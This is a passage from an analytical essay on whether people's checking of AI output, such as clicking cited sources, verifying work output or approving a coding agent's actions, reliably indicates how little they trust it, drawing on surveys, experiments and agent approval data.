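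Li and Aral also report that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time on them and clicked more, by 0.1 clicks for each extra point of trust. More clicks on sources would be good evidence against the inverse measure, but this result tells us almost nothing about whether people opened sources. According to the paper's supplement, they counted every click on the page, including clicks on its six rating questions. Answering those questions would take at least six of the eight to nine clicks people made per page on average. Only 785 of the 4,085 people in this analysis had links to click.

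The time data are a little more useful, though time spent on a page is only a loose measure of checking. Each extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page that took roughly 50 seconds. That is the direction the inverse measure predicts, but trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in time. The differences between randomly assigned groups were larger:

| Change to a plain AI answer | Effect on trust (seven-point scale) | Effect on time per page |
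|---|---|---|
| Adding links to sources | +0.09 | +5.9 seconds |
| Highlighting uncertain statements | −0.16 | −5.1 seconds |
| Presenting the same text as ordinary search | +0.04 | −2.5 seconds |

Only the last change fits the inverse measure, and its effect on trust didn't hold up in a second statistical test. Links increased both trust and the time people spent, while highlighting reduced both. Links give people more to look at. Highlighting may leave them with less to check, because they no longer have to work out which statements are doubtful.

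People with links also made about 0.33 more clicks per page than people without them. If all these extra clicks were on sources, that would be about one source click for every three answers, far more than in Pew's data. The difference shrank as people moved through the nine questions, so some people may only have been trying out the links.

### Trusting people say they click more

The strongest evidence for the opposite relationship comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. The institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. About half had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week. Of these, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

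Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Half of the people who had seen AI answers trusted them, so the overall figure of 33% implies that the rate was also about 20% among people with no view either way. Clicking seems to be more common among people who trust AI answers but about equally common in the other two groups, rather than rising steadily with trust.

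In the Reuters Institute's survey, seven in ten people said they opened a cited source at least sometimes. The Institute warns that people may not do what they say they do, but it describes its figures as "broadly in line" with Pew's tracking data. That is hard to accept, because Pew's data imply that far fewer people opened a source. Pew's panel made 91,121 visits to Google search pages in a month. If 18% of those pages had a summary, and people clicked on a cited source in 1% of them, the panel made roughly 160 such clicks. About 520 members of the panel had seen a summary, so even if nobody clicked twice, at most about three in ten of them opened a source.

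Some of this gap may come from differences between the studies. Pew covered only Americans, a few months earlier, and rounded its figure to 1%. "Sometimes" could also mean less than once a month, but a third of people said "always" or "often", which could hardly mean that.

People may also forget most of their searches and remember the few that mattered. Someone who clicks whenever a question is important could honestly report clicking "often", even if most of their searches are about opening hours and actors' ages. Others may count the ordinary results below the summary as its sources. Some people who don't check sources will say they do because they feel they should.

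The survey also gives everyone equal weight, while the log gives more weight to people who search a lot. Suppose a third of people see two AI summaries a week and open a source for one of them, while the rest see 50 a week and never open a source. A survey would correctly show that 33% of people often click through, and a log would correctly show that they did so in 1% of visits. Real people probably don't divide this neatly, but a smaller difference of the same kind could explain part of the gap.

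### A percentage of what?

The choice of denominator can change a click rate even when all the figures come from the same survey. For its 2026 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute asked people how often they clicked through from chatbots to original news sources. Press Gazette reported that 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often did. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives the figure as 4%. Both figures are correct, because the 4% is a share of all respondents. Only 9% of respondents in the 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is about 4%.

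The two figures are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news in the same sentence as the 4% who regularly click through. A reader would naturally take the second figure as a share of active users too, which is about ten times too low. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, used the other figure and wrote that "only 42%" of chatbot users regularly click through. The same survey answers could therefore be used to report that almost nobody checks sources or that nearly half of users do.

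The report also gives figures of 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, again as shares of all respondents. *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), a Reuters Institute podcast with one of the report's authors, explains that the figure for chatbots is lower largely because so few people use them for news. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people are far less willing to click through from chatbots.

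Comparisons between countries have the same problem:

| | South Korea | UK |
|---|---|---|
| People who use chatbots for news | 14% | 4% |
| All respondents who regularly click through | 8% | 1% |
| Chatbot news users who regularly click through | 56% | About 25% |

South Koreans appear eight times as likely as Britons to click through if the denominator is everyone, but only about twice as likely if it is people who use chatbots for news. (The British 25% comes from dividing two small, rounded numbers, so it could be well off.)

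The wrong denominator can even create a relationship between trust and clicks. In the 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted the news they got from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 use chatbots for news, and that 42% of them regularly click through *whether or not they trust the chatbot*:

| | People | Of these, chatbot users | Of these, regular clickers | Share of all people in the row |
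|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust chatbots for news | 197 | 44 | 18 | 9% |
| Don't trust them | 803 | 56 | 24 | 3% |

In this example, trusting people are three times as likely to click through, although trust affects only who becomes a user, not what users do. The 2025 survey avoided the most obvious form of this error because it compared only people who had seen an AI answer. But Google puts its summaries at the top of the page whether or not anyone wants them, so someone who distrusts AI may see the summary and scroll past it to the ordinary results. They wouldn't click on its sources because they wouldn't be relying on it and would have nothing to check.

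### Why might trusting people click more?

The Reuters Institute favors the explanation that people use the links to dig deeper. People may be more inclined to read an answer's sources if they think the answer is right. The 2026 survey partly supports this. Among people who click through from chatbots to news, 51% said they wanted more detail. But 44% said they wanted to verify the facts and 43% to find out about the source, according to The Decoder. People could evidently give more than one reason, and they gave the last two more often for chatbots than for search engines or social media. Doubt and curiosity are therefore both common motives, and a click looks the same in the log either way. To show that curiosity explains the gap between 46% and 20%, researchers would need to know whether trusting people click for different reasons from everyone else.

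The institute also mentions the possibility that checking builds trust, because people who check a good tool mostly find that it is right. One respondent in the 2025 survey trusted AI for "factual answers that can be verified by non-AI sources". Ding and colleagues found no sign of this effect, since ratings did not rise after people checked a relevant citation. However, their participants could see only the page's address, and three more answers may be too few for trust to grow.

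Some people may also click more on everything. In the model from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, for simple keyword searches, an AI summary was associated with roughly half the odds of clicking on a search result. The differences between people were much larger. A person one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. If people who enjoy exploring the web also like AI tools, they would report both more trust and more clicks.

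Age differences are too small to explain why people who trusted AI answers in the 2025 survey clicked through more than those who distrusted them. Younger people did trust the answers slightly more and click more. Nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 24 said they often clicked through, compared with 28% of those 55 and over. But even if every trusting person were in the youngest group and every distrustful person in the oldest, age alone would produce a gap of about 12 points, less than half of the 26 points in the survey. Interest in the subject or experience with AI might explain more.

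People may ignore an AI answer's sources because they distrust the answer and give up on it, or because they trust it so completely that the sources seem unnecessary. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which about a third of people felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and the same proportion felt no need to if they completely trusted it. The finding concerns trust in the publisher behind the answer as well as in the AI, and it is based on what people say they would do. The study Reeves describes came from a publishers' trade association, whose members want more clicks. If the pattern is real, a linear correlation between trust and clicking could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how many people completely trust the source and how many completely distrust it.

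Finally, trusting people may overstate their clicks more than others do. Some people tend to answer any survey question positively, so they would report both more trust and more clicks. The comparison with Pew suggests that overstatement is common, so trusting people wouldn't have to overstate much more than others to produce the 26-point gap. This explanation also fits the browsing logs in *The Decision to Verify*, where more trusting people opened fewer ordinary websites. But that experiment gave people factual questions, so they had less reason to browse out of curiosity than they do in everyday searching.

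The survey and Ding and colleagues' experiment could both be right. The survey compares people by their trust in AI answers in general, while Ding and colleagues asked people to rate each answer. As in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, more trusting people may check more than others, even if each person checks less when their own trust is higher. Ding and colleagues' model can't confirm this because it does not separate differences between people from differences between the answers each person rated.

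Pew is well placed to study what clicking on sources shows about trust, because its panel members answer surveys and share their browsing. Researchers could ask them how much they trust AI summaries and how often they click, then compare the answers with their browsing records. The researchers would still need to ask some people why they clicked, preferably soon afterward, while they could remember.

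## Do workers who are confident in generative AI verify it less?

Employees have more reason to check AI output than most people using a search engine, because a mistake at work can end up in a contract or a patient leaflet. Researchers have studied this checking mainly through surveys, in which workers who are more confident in AI tend to report examining its output less. But "examining" covers different things in different surveys, and few researchers have watched workers check AI output.

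### Confidence in the tool and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each person to describe three real tasks, if possible one that involved creating something, one finding information and one getting advice. After discarding vague and duplicate answers, they had 936 examples, including a nurse's leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and a lawyer's search for laws that applied to a case.

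For each task, participants used a five-point scale to rate their confidence in the AI tool's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the output. They also said whether they had done any critical thinking, and answered yes for 59% of the tasks. Finally, they answered general questions about how much they trusted generative AI and how much they tended to reflect on their work.

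The researchers then estimated how the odds of a "yes" (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) changed with each rating when the others stayed the same:

| Increase in | Coefficient | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI tool for this task (one point) | −0.69 | Half as high |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI (one point) | 0.26 | 30% higher |
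| Confidence in evaluating the output (one point) | 0.31 | 36% higher |
| Tendency to reflect on work (one standard deviation) | 0.52 | 68% higher |
| General trust in generative AI (one standard deviation) | −0.01 | No detectable change |

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking about a task. With one more point of confidence in the AI tool, the chance would fall to about 43%, and with two more points to about 27%.

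Workers who were more confident in themselves, however, were more likely to think critically about AI output, which makes it harder to infer trust from checking. Suppose an accountant and a new assistant both rate their confidence in ChatGPT at four out of five for summarizing a tax rule. The accountant rates their confidence in doing it without AI at five, and the assistant rates theirs at one. According to the model, the accountant's odds of thinking critically about the summary would be nearly three times the assistant's. A researcher who saw only their scrutiny would conclude that the assistant trusted ChatGPT more, although both had given it the same rating.

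Some participants doubted their ability to do a task, such as writing a legal letter, and accepted the AI version by default. Checking is more worthwhile for experts because they are more likely to spot an error.

General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference, but Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task may already capture its influence. If trusting people scrutinize less because they feel more confident about each task, a model that holds task confidence constant won't show the effect of their trust.

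### Is critical thinking the same as verification?

Before asking their questions, the researchers gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, verifying that code was accurate and looking for bias in an analysis. Only the second is clearly verification. Participants also counted setting goals, rewriting prompts and adjusting style as critical thinking. One teacher noticed that her AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers, so she changed the prompt. This took careful inspection of the output, but it didn't involve establishing whether anything was true.

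Many of the workers described verifying the AI tool's output. Of the 319, 114 had compared it with other sources or with what they already knew, and 23 had looked up references that the tool cited. At most 43% of participants had done either of these. Another 125 had tested the output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran without errors.

The statistical model can't separate these activities, because its outcome was a single yes or no. Confident workers might stop polishing the style of AI text but keep checking its facts, or do the reverse, and the coefficient could be −0.69 in either case.

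Participants may also have applied the label "critical thinking" unevenly. Someone who compares a sales figure with one they remember has checked it, but may not think of that as critical thinking. Lee and colleagues noticed that people sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it, often when they were satisfied with the AI response. Satisfied people are probably also confident in the tool, so some of the relationship between confidence and critical thinking could come from how participants described their work.

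The survey's figures on effort have the same problem. In 55% of the examples to which the question applied, workers said that evaluating and quality checking took less effort with AI than without it, and in 16% they said it took more. Workers who reported less effort might have checked less, but they might also have found the same checks easier or had the AI tool do some of them.

### Which came first, the confidence or the scrutiny?

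Participants reported their confidence and their critical thinking at the same time, after they finished the work. Mistakes they found by checking may therefore have lowered their confidence, as may also have happened in several of the chatbot experiments.

Differences between tasks could also produce this relationship. AI tools are good at turning rough notes into meeting minutes, and a mistake in the minutes is seldom serious, so workers may be confident about such tasks and also see little need to check. The model controlled for whether a task involved creation, information or advice, but not for how much an error would matter. This mattered to participants, of whom 116 mentioned wanting to avoid bad outcomes as a reason to think critically and 55 said they hadn't bothered because the task was trivial.

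With three tasks per person, the researchers could test whether the same worker scrutinizes AI output less when more confident in it. However, the published model has a single coefficient for confidence, which combines that comparison with differences between workers. The relationship within each worker can run in the opposite direction to the relationship between workers, as with Ana, Ben and Carla and their machines.

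Workers' own explanations give some support to treating less verification as a sign of more trust. When they described what had kept them from thinking critically, 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on AI, more than mentioned any other obstacle. Others were short of time or didn't consider checking part of their job. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. That copy would look unchecked in a record of the worker's own checks, even if colleagues had verified it thoroughly.

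### Two-thirds of employees have done what?

The most quoted figure on unchecked AI output at work is 66%, the share of employees who said they had ever "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, although only those with jobs answered the questions about work. The 66% combines employees who said they did this rarely (24%) with those who said sometimes, often or very often (42%). The remaining 34% said never.

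The 66% includes everyone who didn't answer "never", even an employee who once pasted in a paragraph without reading it properly and has been careful since.

Later accounts often drop this detail. TechInformed reported that many employees "rely on AI-generated output without checking its accuracy (66%)", which implies a regular habit, although the figure includes people who may have done so only once. Checking accuracy is also narrower than "evaluating the information", since someone can evaluate a summary by judging whether it is useful without checking that it is right. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* is closer to the question's wording. It says that two-thirds "have used AI output in their work without evaluating it", but omits that more than a third of them had done so only rarely.

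Yet in the same survey, more than nine in ten employees said they verify AI output at least occasionally. The survey asked how often they did five things, including verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it and considering a tool's limitations. For each of the five, no more than 7% answered "never", and on average about half said they did these things most of the time or always. This is compatible with two-thirds having at some point relied on AI output without evaluating it, because an employee who checks 95 outputs out of 100 belongs to both groups.

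The Melbourne researchers combined the five habits into a measure of critical engagement. Trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement (−0.24), while AI literacy, which includes feeling able to use AI tools effectively, predicted more (0.41). Lee and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern for confidence in the tool and confidence in one's own ability to evaluate it.

General trust mattered in the Melbourne model but not in the other one, probably because the Melbourne survey didn't ask about confidence in AI for particular tasks. Without that rating in the model, any influence that general trust has through task-specific confidence would appear as an effect of general trust. The outcomes also differ, since critical engagement includes thinking about the ethics of AI content.

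Employees with AI training were more likely than untrained employees to trust AI at work. They were also more likely to engage critically with it most of the time (53% against 40%) and to report inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%). People who use AI constantly have more opportunities both to check and to skip a check, but the difference in complacent use remained after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. If checking is used as an inverse measure of trust, trained employees appear less trusting than untrained ones based on critical engagement, but more trusting based on complacent use.

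### Feeling sure without checking more

O'Brien and colleagues reused the three confidence questions in their September 2026 paper on researchers who write code with AI. Researchers' confidence in evaluating the AI's output correlated with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30), but hardly at all with the number of different checks they described (0.05).

Trust may partly replace verification, so that people feel sure about the code because they feel sure about the tool. O'Brien and colleagues consider this possible but point out that the written accounts lack detail. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may have compared every number with what they expected.

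The number of checks is a poor measure of thoroughness because some tasks need only one. Of the 100 accounts about charts, 56 described looking at the chart, and one researcher called the result "literally visually validated". Looking is a complete check if the task was to thicken a line or change a color. For debugging, 31 of 88 accounts described running the code and nothing else. If an error message disappears, something has changed, but the fix may also have altered part of the analysis unnoticed. One person processing data made two small mock files with known answers and ran the code on them, which is a far better test than seeing whether the code finishes.

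To say that these programmers checked too little, a researcher would need a list of the checks each task requires, which the AutoCAMS experimenters had. O'Brien and colleagues decline to judge, and propose asking whether the evidence comes from outside the exchange with the AI tool. A calculation by hand, an earlier result or a colleague's opinion would count, but the tool's explanation of its own code would not. Independent checks were uncommon by that standard, with 7.5% of accounts describing a comparison with a known result and 8.9% describing consulting documentation or published work.

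In the second study from that month, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, try CoSLR for about 15 minutes. CoSLR drafts systematic literature reviews. It proposes research questions, search terms and finally a report, and at several points a person has to confirm the result before it continues.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept the output unchecked. But nobody completed a review, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone examined the drafts.

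The question also assumes that people who trust the summaries more check them less, which is what researchers studying trust and checking would want to test. Because it asks about both at once, the answers can't show whether that is true. Someone who thought the summaries were excellent but would still check them before publication could reasonably have chosen either a 2 or a 5.

A person can pass each of the checkpoints with a single confirmation, so a log would record a completed check whether they had spent an hour on the report or hadn't read it at all. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more at the riskiest stages, such as opening a cited source before continuing.

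### What can a record of finished work show?

Observing people at work avoids some of these problems, but such studies are rarer than surveys. O'Brien and colleagues describe one in which 22 professional analysts checked analyses done by AI. The analysts began by looking at what the tool had done and turned to the data when something seemed wrong. Two analysts who trust a tool equally could therefore leave very different records of checking because only one of them came across a strange number.

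Edits are easy to count but have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that someone may think hard before using AI text unchanged. Someone may also rewrite every sentence to sound less like a chatbot without checking any facts.

Time spent on review seems more promising, especially in software teams, where one programmer often reads another's changes before they take effect. But that time depends on how much there is to review. Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review 20 changes, or half an hour each. If AI tools help the team write 40 changes a week and the reviewers get no extra time, they have 15 minutes for each. Judged by review time, they would seem to trust the code twice as much, though their opinion of it might be the same or worse.

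The team also could not show that quality had held up just by counting how many changes it later reversed. A team reverses a change only when someone finds a problem, and hurried reviewers may find fewer problems. The count would be more convincing if automated tests or users' complaints revealed mistakes regardless of how long reviewers spent.

### Approving an agent's actions

A chatbot gives its user an answer to check before using it. A coding agent also edits files and runs commands, so the user can check each action beforehand, watch the work in progress or examine the finished program. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires users to approve each action by hand, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's own analysis.

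This produces many recorded checks, but they are hard to interpret. Users approved 97% of individual requests, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) treats that as a sign that confirmation prompts have become rubber stamps. That may be true, but users would also have approved 97% if 3% of the requests were bad and they rejected exactly those. If 10% were bad, users must have approved at least seven out of every ten bad requests. A researcher therefore also needs to know how many requests deserved rejection. An experimenter could find out by planting some bad ones, much as the spacecraft experiments included a wrong diagnosis.

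The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If each approval is a check, experienced users check much less, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

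The rise in automatic approval probably reflects more than growing trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic suggests that trust builds steadily but acknowledges that some people may simply be changing a default setting to suit themselves. The experienced users are also unusual. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it came out in February must have averaged about five a day. Wary users may have quit long before that, leaving a more trusting group.

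### Does interrupting make up for it?

By a rough calculation, the extra interruptions might make up for the missing approvals, depending on how many requests a work step involves. If a step involves seven requests and users reject 3% of those they see, each independently of the others, someone approving by hand would reject something in about 19% of steps. If automatic approval spreads to another 20% of sessions, users would miss something they would have rejected in about 4% of all steps, which roughly equals the rise in interruptions. Users would correct the agent less often than before if each step involved 20 requests, and more often if it involved two.

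Even an equal number of corrections wouldn't protect users equally, because rejecting a command stops it from running, while an interruption may come after the agent has already deleted a file.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of how closely people watch, because a log contains only the occasions when they stepped in. Suppose two programmers each have an agent carry out 100 steps. One watches 90 steps of an easy project, where one in ten needs correcting, and the other watches 30 steps of a hard project, where three in ten do. Both would interrupt nine times. A third programmer who watches every step and sees no mistakes will have the same log as someone who never checked.

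Automatic approval makes the user something like the supervisor in the older control-room models, who decides when to look, and the gaps between looks can be long. In the longest 0.1% of work stretches, the time Claude Code ran before stopping grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. These times don't show whether the user was reading along.

According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. A user who expects these questions can reasonably monitor it less, but the agent won't ask about mistakes it makes with high confidence.

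Much of the remaining checking happens after the agent has finished. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from verification by the programmer to evidence that the agent can supply, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a result. It also describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. A programmer who stops approving commands because another agent screens them may trust the first agent no more than before.

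Tests can be excellent evidence, and an agent can run hundreds of them in the time a person takes to read one file. They are less useful if the agent has misunderstood the task, because it may write tests based on the same misunderstanding. Most of the researchers in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues were not yet using agents in 2025, but the paper predicts that scientists who do will spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks are suitable. Approval logs don't record that judgment. Someone who approves every action automatically but spends an afternoon testing the finished program on data with known answers has checked it more thoroughly than someone who clicked "approve" 200 times, yet the log would show no checks for the first person and 200 for the second.

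## Why do people check what they trust, or leave unchecked what they distrust?

Checking is a misleading inverse measure of trust for people who trust a system but check it anyway, and for people who distrust it but don't check. If both groups are large enough, trust and checking will look unrelated. In July 2026, Pyae reported that the two appeared unrelated in a group of frequent chatbot users.

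### A correlation of 0.01

Pyae had 153 people rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About 67% agreed that they double-check, and 37% that they trust the answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

This is good evidence against a strong inverse relationship among these people, but they were an unusual group. Seven in ten were students, most were in computing or engineering, and Pyae recruited them from technology-oriented online communities. They also reported their own checking, and people may overstate how much they check. Ryser and colleagues cite an industry index in which fewer than a third of users verify AI output.

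A single question is also a noisy measure of trust or of checking. If the trust question and the checking question each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as −0.15, which is at the edge of Pyae's interval.

The result also depends on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Without them, the correlation is −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still compatible with no relationship, but also with the correlations of about −0.25 between trust and drivers' gaze.

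Researchers often remove people who give the same answer to every question, because they may not have read them. But these people's answers about trust and checking are therefore the same, so this screen can't remove anyone who fits the inverse measure well. Someone who honestly agreed with everything would both trust the chatbot and double-check it, which is the combination Pyae says is common, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

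### Is checking just a routine?

Pyae distinguishes evaluating an output from intervening in it. Evaluating means checking whether an answer is acceptable without changing it, while intervening means asking the chatbot to rephrase, telling it that it is wrong, or insisting on approving its actions first. More trusting people were slightly more likely to endorse these interventions (correlations of 0.19 to 0.23), but the relationship was no longer significant when Pyae used rank correlations.

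The distinction matters because Loi and colleagues count stepping in to correct things as monitoring. By that definition, Pyae's results would show that more trusting people monitor slightly more. However, Pyae asked whether people feel comfortable correcting a chatbot and whether they prefer to approve its actions, not how often they do either.

Pyae proposes the term "routine epistemic governance" for verification, meaning a habit of making sure one's beliefs are well founded, and compares it to proofreading. A careful writer rereads every email, even without suspecting a mistake in it. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but still always checked its response. If people decide once to check all answers of a certain kind, their trust in any one answer makes little difference to whether they check it.

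Trust may still affect whether people adopt the routine or keep it. Doubt seems to have started the habit for another of Pyae's respondents, who always rechecked calculations because chatbots had made mistakes in calculus. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Some respondents said they had checked at first but felt less need to as they came to trust the AI.

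Many people don't seem to have a fixed routine for checking. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always, while 14 people said always and 39 said never. The browsing records in *The Decision to Verify* look more like routines, since most participants visited ordinary websites either for every question or for none. But trust helped predict which of these two groups a participant fell into, so checking can be a habit and still depend on trust.

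### Having to answer for the result

People at work often check because they may have to defend what they hand over. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), on small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a sales and marketing lead who looks for reference points to defend an AI tool's output even when it seems "quite correct". One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents always checked, "as I am responsible for the results".

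Experiments on accountability began with the cockpit research. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that making people accountable reduced both omission and commission errors. Wilkins found only one other published study of accountability in work with automation, and it also found an effect. Fewer errors don't prove that people checked more, though, since they may have read the same information more carefully.

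In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in airline-style cockpits and tried to make some of them feel more accountable. This had no significant effect on performance, perhaps because the experimenters could add little to the accountability that pilots already feel. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might well both feel accountable and check more.

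The rule for checking a single output (check if p × d × L > c) covers part of this, because blame adds to the loss from an undetected error. But it leaves out the value of being able to show that one checked. Call that value b. A check is then worthwhile when:

p × d × L + b > c

If the benefit of checking, apart from catching errors (b), is greater than the cost (c), a person should check even when the probability of an error (p) is zero. Suppose a lawyer is certain that an AI tool has cited real cases. Looking them up costs $20, and being able to tell a judge that they did so is worth $50 to the lawyer. The lawyer will look up every case, and the record of those checks won't show how likely they thought an error was.

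Checking can have substantial value for users who may be blamed for a system's errors. Courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filings with fabricated citations, treating these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*). Managers may be no more forgiving. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that outside observers may hold users responsible for a bad outcome even when they were right to trust the system.

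### Instructions and the wish to learn

Some people check because they have to. A company AI policy required one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents to check every response. In the spacecraft task, the experimenters told students to cross-check every diagnosis.

A task can also make a check unavoidable. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial used trained athletes. If the task is to say whether the evidence supports the claim, a person can copy the AI's verdict. If the task is to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to examine the evidence themselves. In Trattner's model, the chance of a check is:

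q = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 if the task requires a check and 0 if the person could copy the answer. The chance that they check by choice, h, falls as they come to see the AI as more reliable. When T is 1, h drops out, so trust doesn't affect whether they check.

Suppose that when checking is optional, people who trust a tool check 20% of the time and people who distrust it check 60%. If 80% of their tasks require a check, the two groups will check 84% and 92% of the time overall. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to eight, although the groups differ in trust as much as before. Trattner's model is supported by simulations but not yet by data, and it assumes that people do the required check in earnest, whereas employees can ignore a company rule.

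People may also check in order to learn, like the office worker testing a new chatbot. Others may check to keep their own skills. Trattner cites an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A student who knows this might work through the chatbot's solutions while fully expecting them to be right.

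There is less evidence that people check because they are curious about the system itself. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that students compared AI answers with lecture notes and textbooks but did not seem curious about the model. Curiosity about the subject is probably more common, and it may be why people who trust AI search answers say they click on the sources more often.

### Distrust without checking

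People who distrust an answer can ignore it instead of checking it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) uses the established term "disuse" for rejecting a system's output because of too little trust, even when the output would help. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 37% of respondents didn't use generative AI for work or personal tasks, and non-users reported the least trust. They presumably check very little AI output because they don't request any.

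Leaving such people out of a study can also create an inverse relationship. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, with 25 in each combination of high or low trust and frequent or rare checking, so that trust and checking are unrelated. If the 25 who distrust the chatbot and rarely check it stop using it, everyone left who distrusts it checks often, compared with half of those who trust it. The correlation among the remaining 75 people is −0.5. Pyae surveyed mostly frequent users, so if disuse works this way, that sample should have made an inverse relationship easier to find.

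Other people use an answer without caring much whether it is right. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents used AI only for entertainment or for unimportant tasks and saw no need to check. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verify factual content, but only 37% said the same of creative ideas. With creative ideas, such as a list of party themes, it isn't clear what would count as an error.

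An older experiment shows that people can doubt an automated aid and still fail to check it. In Skitka's *Automation*, students did a flight simulation with an aid that told them which buttons to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions.

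These students thought the aid was usually right, so they didn't exactly distrust it. But they expected nearly one in five of its instructions to be wrong, and looking at a gauge took a moment. They were also busy keeping a moving target centered with a joystick, and a mistake may not have mattered much to them because they were fulfilling a course requirement. Skitka didn't record where they looked, so some may have seen the correct reading and followed the aid anyway.

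Finally, people may doubt an answer but lack the knowledge to judge it, and if they expect to miss an error, they have little reason to look for one. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that 86% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem and 59% the solution to a complex one, although only about 22 people answered.

Checking without enough knowledge may not help. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification, but they reported less progress in judging whether an output was accurate.

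### Telling the four combinations apart

Each combination of trust and checking describes a recognizable person. These four are composites, though most resemble people in the surveys:

| | Checks often | Checks rarely |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A sales lead who thinks the chatbot's market figures are right but looks up sources in case a client asks | A longtime user who checked at first, found few mistakes and stopped |
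| **Low trust** | An engineer who has caught the chatbot inventing references and now opens every one | A commuter who sees an AI summary above the search results, doesn't believe it and scrolls past |

A simple count of checks would put the sales lead with the engineer, and the longtime user with the commuter.

To distinguish the two people who rarely check, the most useful additional observation is whether they use the answer, because the longtime user acts on it and the commuter doesn't. But use is good evidence of trust only if an error would matter to the person, because people also use answers they doubt when a mistake would have no consequences. A researcher could look for answers that someone used without checking in work with their name on it.

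For the two who check often, it helps to know which outputs they check. The engineer will probably check mostly references, where the chatbot has failed before, and the sales lead whatever a client is likely to question, even if it is almost certainly right. An experimenter could also tell both that nobody will ask for their sources. The sales lead would then have much less reason to check, while the engineer would have nearly as much as before.

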